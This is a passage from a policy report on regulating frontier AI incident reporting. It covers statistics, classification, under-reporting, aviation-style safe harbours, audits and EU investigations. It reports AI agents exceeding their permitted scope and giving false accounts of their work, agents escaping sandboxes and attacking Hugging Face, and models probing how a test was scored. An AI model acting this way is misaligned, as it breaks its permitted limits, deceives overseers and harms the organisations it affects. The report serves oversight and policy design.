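The small number of reports also limits what statistics can show. Disclosures from summer and autumn 2026 suggest that four large developers would together produce eight to 20 reports a month. At that rate, collecting the 460 reports in the invented table would take roughly two to five years. Drug regulators turned to statistics because they had too many reports to read. AI regulators do not yet have that problem, so for the next few years an official who reads every report and remembers the earlier ones will probably find more than one who relies on a formula. Statistics are still useful for checking that official's impressions, because people often see patterns in coincidences.

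A model like GPT-6 Astra can have a successor within months, so each developer will have replaced its models many times over two to five years. If Developer A's 60 reports were spread evenly over four versions, each version would have three scope reports out of 15. The ratio for each would still be 4, but the confidence interval would widen to about 1.3 to 12. With six versions, each would have two scope reports out of 10, which is below the required minimum of three.

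Combining the versions restores the larger numbers but can hide a fault that is new in one of them. All 12 scope reports might concern the latest version, in which case the regulator should worry mainly about that version. It needs to be able to group reports both by version and across versions, so each report should state the exact version and the earlier version the company developed it from. California's form does not even have to identify the model involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the European Commission's more demanding reporting template, which identifies a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions.

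A report may need to include more than the model's version number, because the same model can behave very differently with new instructions, tools or safeguards, and a developer can change these without further training. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's account of its May workshop stressed detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, supporting infrastructure and dependencies on other companies. If developers keep such records, a report could refer to the relevant entry instead of repeating the details.

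How often the regulator should look for trends also depends on how long models stay in use. Signals about medicines seem to become less reliable the longer a product has been on the market, so the European Medicines Agency suggests varying the effort spent on detecting them over a product's life. A frontier model's whole time in use may be no longer than the early period for a drug. Monthly summaries, the interval that studies of drug screening have examined, would therefore be more useful for AI than annual ones.

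### Common categories

Companies must use the same name for a behaviour before anyone can calculate the share of reports that concern it. The European Medicines Agency calls a shared classification a precondition for automated screening. Medicine has a standard dictionary, MedDRA, that arranges reactions in levels from broad to specific. Screening at the second most specific level has worked well.

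There are several competing schemes for classifying AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found that some classify incidents by cause and others by harm. The AI Incident Database, which consists mostly of press reports, hosts several of these schemes, but none has been applied to all of its entries. Official definitions also differ on whether an event that caused no harm counts as an incident.

The choice of category can have a large effect on the statistics. If an agent leaves its permitted task and then gives a false account of what it did, the developer could file the case under "outside permitted scope" or "deception". If Developer A filed half of its 12 cases under "deception", it would have six scope reports out of 60, and its ratio would fall from 4 to 2 with no change in how its models behaved. The confidence interval would then run from about 0.8 to 4.8, so the signal would no longer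 meet the rule.

Drug regulators treat two overlapping terms as synonyms if the person making the report could not reasonably be expected to choose between them without a specialist's assessment. By that test, "deceived the user" and "gave a false account of its work" should probably be one category. Leaving the permitted task and lying about it are different actions, so the form should let a company tick both.

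Sidhu and colleagues point out that a regulator needs one legal definition of a reportable event but can classify each report in several ways. A report could have one label for the behaviour, another for the harm and a third for the suspected cause, each marked as known or suspected. About ten behaviour labels would be enough to begin with. If all developers together file 60 reports a quarter, ten categories would average six reports each, while 100 categories would mostly be empty.

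The categories will also have to change. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the AI methods used before transformers, the design behind today's language models. But after a category changes, a rise in reports may reflect only the new definition. The regulator can avoid this by keeping the original descriptions and reclassifying old reports whenever it changes the categories. With a few hundred reports, this would take perhaps a few days.

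Industry and researchers largely agree on the need for clear terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, making the results impossible to compare. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions as well as clear ones. The paper would also leave near misses mostly to voluntary sharing. Trends in near misses would then be hard to interpret, since a rise might only mean that one more company had started to take part.

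NIST has begun work on terminology, but slowly. More than 400 people attended its workshop on 14 May, and ExecutiveGov lists consistent terms for classifying incidents among the topics discussed. NIST's planned guidance has two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents and one on misuse or malfunction. A hidden instruction on a web page that makes an agent delete a stranger's files would fall under both, so a common scheme would have to allow for such overlaps. NIST has set no deadlines for this work, according to MeriTalk.

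### Usage figures

The doubling of use in the Poisson example is realistic. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) worked through a real case in which the raw count and the rate moved in opposite directions. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support.

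Nobody had counted this directly. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and figures on how well successive models responded. The researchers combined these with estimates of how many Americans used ChatGPT and its rivals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
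| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Each conversation had become less likely to produce a harmful response, although more people received one in total. A regulator that saw only the second row would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The falling rate suggests that newer safeguards help, but the total still matters because it counts the people they failed to protect.

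These estimates are rough because the researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. After allowing for uncertainty in the figures, they estimated a probability of about 59% that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. They gave about 10% to each conversation becoming more harmful, and the rest to no clear trend. A regulator could make much better estimates by asking every large developer for the numbers that OpenAI chose to publish.

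California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision records with entries on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database, which draws on press coverage. The monthly numbers were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The pattern of collisions changed at five points in the official records, but only two of those changes appeared in the database. Press coverage was therefore a poor substitute for mandatory reports, even in an industry that journalists follow closely.

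The researchers also used the mileage figures to convert the database's counts into rates. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. They took this to mean that growing use, not growing danger, explained the incidents. That may be right, but even with mileage figures, there were too few incidents to establish that the rate fell. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so chance could easily have produced one of that size.

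AI agents have no obvious equivalent of miles travelled as a measure of use. The number of users would be misleading, because one company may run thousands of agents and an individual may ask one question a week. Hours of agent activity, or the number of tasks in which an agent could reach the internet, would better reflect the opportunity for harm. Developers should report internal use separately, since much of the trouble in 2026 came from their own tests.

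Usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a regulator can spot a trend without the actual totals. A developer could report its use as an index, with the first quarter set at 100. If it filed two reports that quarter and the index later reached 200, the regulator would expect four. Comparing rates between companies would require actual totals in a common unit, which developers could supply in broad bands.

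Usage figures help less with deliberate misuse, because a developer may know how many people use its model but not how many of them are trying to commit a crime. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not disclose their attempts and most failed attacks go unreported.

### Better monitoring

Companies that invest more in detection find more violations to report, and their criteria may change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, lists both among the biases in company disclosures.

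Suppose a developer's agents exceed their scope 100 times in one quarter and its monitor catches 10% of the cases, so the company reports 10. The next quarter, the company cuts the number of cases to 50 and improves the monitor to catch 40% of them, so it reports 20. Its reports have doubled even though its agents exceeded their scope half as often. A regulator that punished the company for this increase would discourage others from improving their monitors.

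To help separate changes in the monitor from changes in the model, developers should tell the regulator whenever they change how they detect a behaviour. They should also keep a sample of older transcripts and run the new monitor on them. If it finds four times as many cases as the old monitor did in the same transcripts, the regulator can adjust the earlier figures. In the example, the regulator would revise the first quarter from 10 reports to 40, and see that the number had since fallen to 20.

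MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigations and protecting any sensitive information in them. This is less of a problem for transcripts of internal tests. Those transcripts are also simpler to interpret, because a developer knows exactly how many runs it carried out and does not need to estimate use.

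### Reports that never arrive

Monitors miss some events, and companies fail to report some of those they find. The best evidence on the size of this problem comes from medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared the adverse reactions each study found using intensive methods with those that had reached official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had never been reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

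Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, but not always. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. In 19 studies that looked for one specific serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

Even life-threatening drug reactions can go largely unreported, and reporting rates can vary widely between settings. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin detach. Over six years, doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 episodes (about 27) to the national programme. But at a single Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

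These numbers should not serve as a forecast for AI. The drug systems relied on many thousands of busy doctors, most of whom had little to gain from filling in a form. A frontier developer has lawyers and a legal duty to report, and sometimes faces a fine if it doesn't. It also has more reason than a doctor to keep quiet, because the report concerns its own product. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that an earlier version of their review found that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting. Knowledge may matter in AI too, since an engineer who doesn't know that an event is reportable will not tell the company's lawyers about it.

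Under-reporting affects some statistics more than others. If every company reports the same 6% of every kind of event, the proportional reporting ratio stays the same on average, although collecting enough reports takes much longer. The ratio becomes biased when companies report some behaviours more readily than others. Counts over time are less reliable because they also change with the overall reporting rate. If the share of events that companies report rises from 6% to 12%, perhaps after a scandal, the number of reports will double without any change in the models.

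The drug studies also suggest a way to measure underreporting by AI developers. An independent reviewer could search a random sample of a developer's transcripts for reportable events and check how many the company had reported. If it had reported four out of ten, the best estimate would be that it misses or withholds 60% of them. With only ten events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the reviewer would need a larger sample or several years of results. Illinois's third-party auditors might be able to do this.

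Automatic monitoring cannot replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the share may be different for misbehaving agents. But outsiders noticed both the Hugging Face attack and the takeover of the German wiki before OpenAI did. A regulator that accepts reports from outsiders can compare them with the developer's own reports and learn something about what the developer's reports leave out.

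### Duplicates and pooling

Accepting reports from more people means receiving several about the same event, which can make raw counts misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public OECD database for harmful chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm in the United States and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

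Confidential reports should contain fewer duplicates than press coverage, but the duty to report to several authorities will create some. From January 2027, a developer may have to tell California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office about the same event, and may also tell the federal centres. The first authority to receive a report could give the event a number, which the developer would quote to the others. Reports from affected parties would not have the number, so staff would have to match them by date and description.

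Removing duplicates also requires a rule about repeated actions. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications, apparently because of a single flaw in a test. Counting 20 incidents would make one flaw look like a widespread problem, while counting one would hide how long the flaw went unnoticed. A report should give both the number of flaws, which the regulator can use for statistics, and the number of actions, which it can use to judge how far the damage spread.

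After removing duplicates, regulators could combine their reports. The EU did this for medicines through EudraVigilance, the database used in the retrospective test. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* describes it as a single repository for reports of suspected serious reactions. The EU has no equivalent for AI. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and nobody has a mandate to combine them.

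Pooling reports would probably add less in AI than it did in medicine. Each country that joins a drug database adds reports about different patients, whereas the same few developers would report many of the same events to each AI regulator. The gain would come mostly from events that only one regime covers, such as the cybersecurity breaches that are reportable in the EU but not in California, and from affected parties who contact only their own government. These extra reports could still be important, because there are so few cases that a handful more may show that an apparent coincidence is part of a pattern.

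Confidentiality rules may prevent regulators from exchanging whole reports. Regulators could instead exchange a table that counts the events in each category by developer and quarter. The table would list each event's ID number so that regulators don't count an event twice, but it would not include training methods or security flaws. If two regulators noticed the same rise, they could seek permission to compare the full reports.

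### Whether any regulator has published a trend

As of December 2026, no regulator is known to have published a trend from confidential AI reports, which is unsurprising. California has been collecting reports for less than a year, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027. New York has not started collecting them. The EU published the final version of its Code in July 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues found no EU requirement to publish combined results and no agreed method for analysing AI incidents over time. California's records on self-driving cars are the nearest example, but they are open to researchers and cover a different kind of AI.

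Regulators may also have too few reports to find a trend. An authority would learn little even from receiving none in its first year. If the true average were three a year, about 5% of years would still have none, so zero reports would be compatible with anything from no reportable events to about three a year, or with many more that companies had failed to notice or report.

When the first figures appear, people will probably read more into them than they can support. Abraham and colleagues recount how the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud in a blog post as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale. A regulator's figures would carry more authority than a blog post, so the regulator should publish any count together with the amount of use, the changes in monitoring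 and the number of companies reporting, or say that it does not know them.

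## Getting complete and honest reports

A regulator can adjust its counts of reported events for growing use of AI and for duplicate reports, but it cannot adjust for events that companies do not report or describe evasively. Companies have reasons to do either, because a candid report can help a plaintiff, a prosecutor or a competitor. Exempting reports from public-records requests removes only some of this risk, because a court can usually still order a company to hand over its own copy.

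### The price of staying silent

Suppose an honest report would cost a company C in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If the company says nothing, the event comes out anyway with probability p, and the company then pays C plus a penalty F for hiding it. Silence is cheaper on average when p × (C + F) is less than C.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is $20 million, p is 30% and F is $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation. Silence then costs $6.3 million on average, while honesty costs $20 million. The table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for honesty to cost no more than silence.

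| Change | Starting value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| A larger penalty for hiding an event | $1 million | About $47 million |
| A higher chance of exposure | 30% | About 95% |
| A safe harbour that makes an honest report cheaper | $20 million | $6.3 million |

Smaller changes would be enough if combined. With a 50% chance of exposure and a $10 million penalty, a safe harbour would only have to reduce the cost of an honest report to $15 million. The model underestimates some companies' willingness to report, since Anthropic published break-ins that apparently no outsider had traced to it. But a reporting law also has to work for the least forthcoming developer.

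### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has mostly worked on the cost of honesty. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood what an air traffic controller had cleared them to do, and all 92 people on board died. Another airline's crew had made much the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The investigation revealed a lack of information sharing, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential reporting scheme. It has run since 1976 and works like this:

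1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends a report to NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a third party, so the report does not go to the agency that punishes pilots.
2. NASA's analysts, who include retired controllers and mechanics and both active and retired pilots, read it. If it concerns an accident or a crime, they forward it to the responsible agencies with the name still attached.
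3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing. It then removes identifying details from the rest.
4. NASA adds the report to a database and warns people who can fix the hazard.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way and brings a case, the pilot can produce the stamped slip and avoid the fine or suspension.

NASA lists four conditions for the last step: the violation was inadvertent, it did not involve matters that the scheme excludes, the reporter has not been found in violation in the previous five years, and the report arrived within ten days of the event. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators, also allows ten days from when the person became aware of the violation or should have. It lists accidents, crimes and cases that show a lack of competence as exclusions.

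Pilots who report get two protections. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using the report as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime, and the waiver removes the punishment if the FAA proves the violation by other means. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's explanation, points out that the waiver does not remove the finding that the pilot broke the rules.

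Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, writes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he once clipped the corner of controlled airspace after mishearing the controller. Another radio call had drowned out part of the message, and he heard "you are cleared" instead of "remain clear". Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on another day. He says he reported it to NASA because the agency had no enforcement power and no interest in assigning blame.

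The scheme receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*, so it does persuade people to file. Its effect on accidents is harder to show, because aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment all improved over the same decades. The reports are also a biased sample. AOPA says pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so the reports probably over-represent mistakes that pilots think the FAA may have noticed.

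### A handful of recognisable companies

An AI regulator would find it harder than NASA to keep the source of a report anonymous, because it would have to hide one company among perhaps half a dozen rather than one pilot among hundreds of thousands. The details that make a report useful also help identify the company. If any of six developers could have filed a report, a reader has a one in six chance of guessing which did. If the report adds that the model was unreleased and was taking a hacking test, and only two of the six were running such tests, the chance rises to one in two. Anyone in the industry would have recognised the Hugging Face attack from even less detail.

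The waiver does not fit companies well either. A pilot who misheard a radio call made an inadvertent mistake. OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face, but it did deliberately switch off their cyber filters, and lawyers could argue about which of those facts matters. The five-year condition would be worse, because the waiver leaves the finding of a violation in place. A company that used the waiver once could lose access to it for five years, while large developers may have several reportable events a month.

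A more basic difference is that the FAA can often learn of an incident without a report. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's essay, observed that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on companies volunteering evidence. In the model above, p is fairly high for a pilot and often low for a developer. Flores also thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of containment failures, which seems right as a political judgement.

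The idea of a neutral recipient transfers better. Accascina objects that SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange, has no equivalent of NASA, because its members would run it and governments would be only "non-controlling observers". The NIST centre is probably the nearest American equivalent, since it writes standards and does not issue fines. But a body without the power to punish usually can't demand documents. Such a body would therefore suit near misses and tips from employees, while reports of actual incidents should still go to an authority that can act on them.

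### Reports from individual employees

The aviation scheme would suit engineers better than their employers. Large developers have thousands of staff, so removing the name from a report can protect the engineer who filed it even when the company is still identifiable. An engineer may also know about a finding that managers decided not to treat as reportable.

Unlike a pilot, an AI engineer has no licence that the regulator could suspend, so a waiver of the regulator's penalties is worth almost nothing to her. She fears losing her job and her shares, or being sued for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. She needs a law against retaliation and a rule that non-disclosure agreements cannot forbid reports to the authorities.

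Removing a reporter's name may not be enough to hide her identity. If only eight people saw a test result and the regulator asks about it, the company can infer that one of them talked. The regulator could instead request every transcript from a month of tests, or put the same question to several developers. This takes longer, so it works poorly when the danger is immediate.

Research on incident reporting often leaves out reports from employees, as Wei and Heim did explicitly. A regulator should design employee and company reporting together, because an employee's report is one of the few ways to discover that a company's report is incomplete.

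### Penalties and employee protection

The EU's fines are far larger than California's for a big company. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk up to $1 million for a violation in California and up to $1.5 billion (3% of revenue) in the EU. California can count each missed report as a separate violation, but the developer would have to miss 1,500 reports to face the same total. New York's amended law allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, still far below the EU maximum for a developer of this size.

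SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects developers who make honest mistakes in early reports. But the prohibition does little to prevent filings that are true but nearly empty, because the statute requires so little information.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that European officials can also require corrective measures. An order to restrict a model could cost a company that depends on European sales more than a fine would.

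SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The staff protections would not cover an engineer on a product team, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A safety researcher might also have to rely on that law if they were worried about a model's rising rate of deception but could not connect it to a catastrophic risk such as 50 deaths.

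The EU route is open to more people. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), anyone working with an AI provider can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report possible violations confidentially. Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate channel. EU whistleblower law now also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, although an engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California law for protection against being fired.

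### The FRONTIER Act and GAAIA

Two federal proposals would change these incentives. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a 269-page discussion draft published in June 2026, covers much of AI policy. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its core as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. Neither had become law by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

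The bill would give developers 72 hours to file a federal report, compared with 15 days in the GAAIA draft. Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if no one was injured, so the Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its use inside the company, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

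This is nearly the opposite of the aviation design, because the department that received a candid report could shut down the model it described. That power may be justified for an imminent catastrophe, but it gives companies a reason to write cautiously about anything less serious.

The bill is weaker on checking reports. A report would need to give only a date, the reason the event qualified and whether it arose from internal use, unless later regulations required more. The department would have no general power to subpoena documents. The FRONTIER Act also left out GAAIA's strong whistleblower provisions, which covered the whole industry and which employees could not sign away. An employee could still use the bill's confidential reporting channel as a member of the public, but the bill would not protect them against dismissal afterwards.

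It would also displace the California, New York and Illinois rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. SB 53's employee protections might survive, since they do not clearly belong to any of those categories. If Congress wants one national system, restoring the GAAIA provisions would be the cheapest improvement, because they need no new agency or staff.

### What a safe harbour should cover

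Kolt and colleagues paired safe harbours with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggested that approved auditors could help detect it. The combination makes sense because a safe harbour without sanctions rewards a company for filing any report, even an inaccurate one.

A reasonable safe harbour would stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the text of a promptly filed report as an admission of fault. It would also waive penalties for an honest error in the first notice and reduce them for a violation that the regulator would not otherwise have discovered.

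The protection should not cancel the claims of people whom the model harmed. If an agent deletes a clinic's records, the clinic should be able to recover its costs whether or not the developer told the state. The protection also should not cover deliberate violations, false reports, or a risk the company knew about and ignored. This last exclusion handles the switched-off filters better than aviation's test of whether a violation was inadvertent. A regulator would ask whether OpenAI had good reason to believe the sandbox would contain the model, and the messages its engineers sent before the attack would help answer that question.

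Companies could abuse even a narrow shield. A lawyer might attach 5,000 damaging documents to a report in the hope of keeping them out of court, so the law should protect the report but not documents that existed before it. A company might also file a vague notice ("a test environment may have behaved unexpectedly in July") as insurance against whatever came out later, so protection should cover only the facts the company disclosed. And a company might keep making the same mistake because it expects protection each time. Aviation's five-year rule is too strict for this purpose, but protection could end if the same fault recurs and the company has not made the repair it promised.

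Timing is the hardest condition to get right. Suppose a company qualified only if it reported within 72 hours of discovery and before anyone else had revealed the event. Here is roughly how that rule would have applied to the 2026 cases.

| Case | What the company did | Would it have qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Found them in its own review and told the European Commission before the public | Possibly, depending on how many days it waited |
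| Philadelphia police tip | Found it in its own review and told the police nine days later | No, though a two-week limit would have let it qualify |
| Australian Medicare portal | Waited about a month after discovery | No |
| Hugging Face attack | Came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement | Only for facts that nobody else had revealed |

The Philadelphia result is uncomfortable because Anthropic found a 72-day-old event that nobody else would have noticed. The limit, like a reporting deadline, should at least run from discovery rather than from the event. The FAA's phrase "should have been aware" reduces the advantage of not looking. A report that arrives in the second week should probably get reduced protection rather than no protection.

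*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours first. This is sensible because nobody knows how much legal protection it takes to change what AI companies write. A pilot limited to near misses would put few victims' claims at risk.

### Independent investigation

Safe harbours reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly, but they do not show whether a company has done so. The GovAI brief notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the developers themselves, not from the mandatory reporting systems. Besides the pilots, it recommends extending those systems to cover near misses and models in training, testing and internal use. Its other four recommendations concern what happens after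 an event.

| GovAI's recommendation | A problem in 2026 that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine after the Hugging Face attack |
| Rules on which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found a break-in from January only in August |
| More reliable attribution of agents to developers | Hugging Face announced an attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out |
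| Repair plans, with checks that the developer has carried them out and lessons shared across the industry | Anthropic described its repairs after the Philadelphia tip, but no authority had a duty to test them |

The January break-in suggests a minimum period for keeping data. Under a six-month limit, Anthropic could have deleted the evidence before it looked. A year would have been enough, provided the developer also kept the details others would need to repeat the test.

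Tracing an agent to its developer is partly a technical problem. An agent could carry an identifier when it contacts an outside system, but one that has escaped its limits may not use it. Records of traffic leaving the developer's network are harder for an agent to avoid, and would let the developer check an accusation quickly. Even a company's staff can be slow to recognise their agent. Flores describes an Alibaba team that first mistook an escape by its ROME agent for an ordinary security breach, and traced it to their training run only by comparing firewall timestamps with training records.

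Better records might also have settled the dispute over what OpenAI's agents did at RubyGems.

#### The METR and Redwood reviews

The reviews of the Hugging Face attack show what an investigation can add. METR reported on the scale of the attack, the agents' shared message board, and why the agents did it. OpenAI had said that the models were looking for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Better security for the answers would address the behavior OpenAI described, but the behavior METR described could arise in any test where a model has a strong incentive to score well.

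The reviewers could not fill the main gap in OpenAI's account. The records they had ended around 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, and left out the irregular activity in May and everything OpenAI did once the attack was public. Because of these omissions and the agreed limits on their questions, the reviewers could explain the agents' behaviour fairly well but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped it sooner. GovAI likewise says that such investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

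Outsiders without legal powers, such as METR and Redwood, have to accept the access a company offers or go without, so the company should not set the terms. A regulator could choose the investigators, give them authority to follow the evidence outside the original dates, and require the developer to answer questions about its decisions.

In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can compel people to give evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent investigation agency for AI. GovAI notes that even the EU system does not require an outside investigation.

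Such an agency should probably have its own statute. In 2022 the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, without a statute, to investigate major hacks. The board's 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft examined the company's failures in detail. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in January 2025, during another investigation.

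### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Regular audits could find problems before anyone knows to investigate. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside auditor and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, which reported from the accord's text, the auditors would assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and the companies would try to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

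The companies later set dates for their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. It is too early to judge the auditors' work.

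The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) noted when relaying a Reuters story about an open letter. In the letter, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for an international body to oversee incident reporting and containment.

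Whom the auditors report to also matters. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that they could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. He said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". But officials who do not receive the audit may not know when to ask for it, because a board could read about a serious failure, order a repair and tell nobody.

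One remedy would be to require auditors to report a qualifying event to the regulator if the company has not done so within, say, five days of hearing about it from them. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower version. It would give outside verification organisations 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government, but would require only the largest developers, roughly five companies, to retain such an organisation. Auditors would also need access to raw transcripts, because they cannot find unlisted incidents if they see only the company's list. A company can also replace an auditor who finds too much, so a regulator should at least hear the reasons for any dismissal.

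### The EU's first information requests

The AI Office can already question developers without waiting for an auditor. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, and it also sent more than 30 companies questions about training data and copyright.

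These requests were about compliance in general. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since.

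The Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the companies' voluntary briefings in July were incomplete, or at least that officials did not want to rely on them. The answers arrived 126 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Regulators can use information requests to check a company's account, but answers that arrive this slowly cannot replace an early report.

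The replies may lead to formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open them against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the regulation's rules on technical access, the selection of independent experts and the procedure for fines. Unlike METR and Redwood, the EU therefore has the power to examine a model on terms that its developer did not choose.

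That power may not cover the events that prompted its use, because the developers can invoke the Act's research exemption. The Commission's answer, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, covers only models that escape and affect the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The broader theory would be much more useful for checking reports, because it would let officials ask about an escape the developer had caught inside its own network, but it seems more likely to be challenged in court.

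## Deciding what is passed on and what is published

Once a regulator has a complete and honest report, someone has to judge how urgent it is, warn the people at risk, tell other agencies and developers what they need to know, and eventually inform the public. Legislators have written fairly detailed rules for how companies file reports, but much vaguer rules for these later decisions.

### Triage

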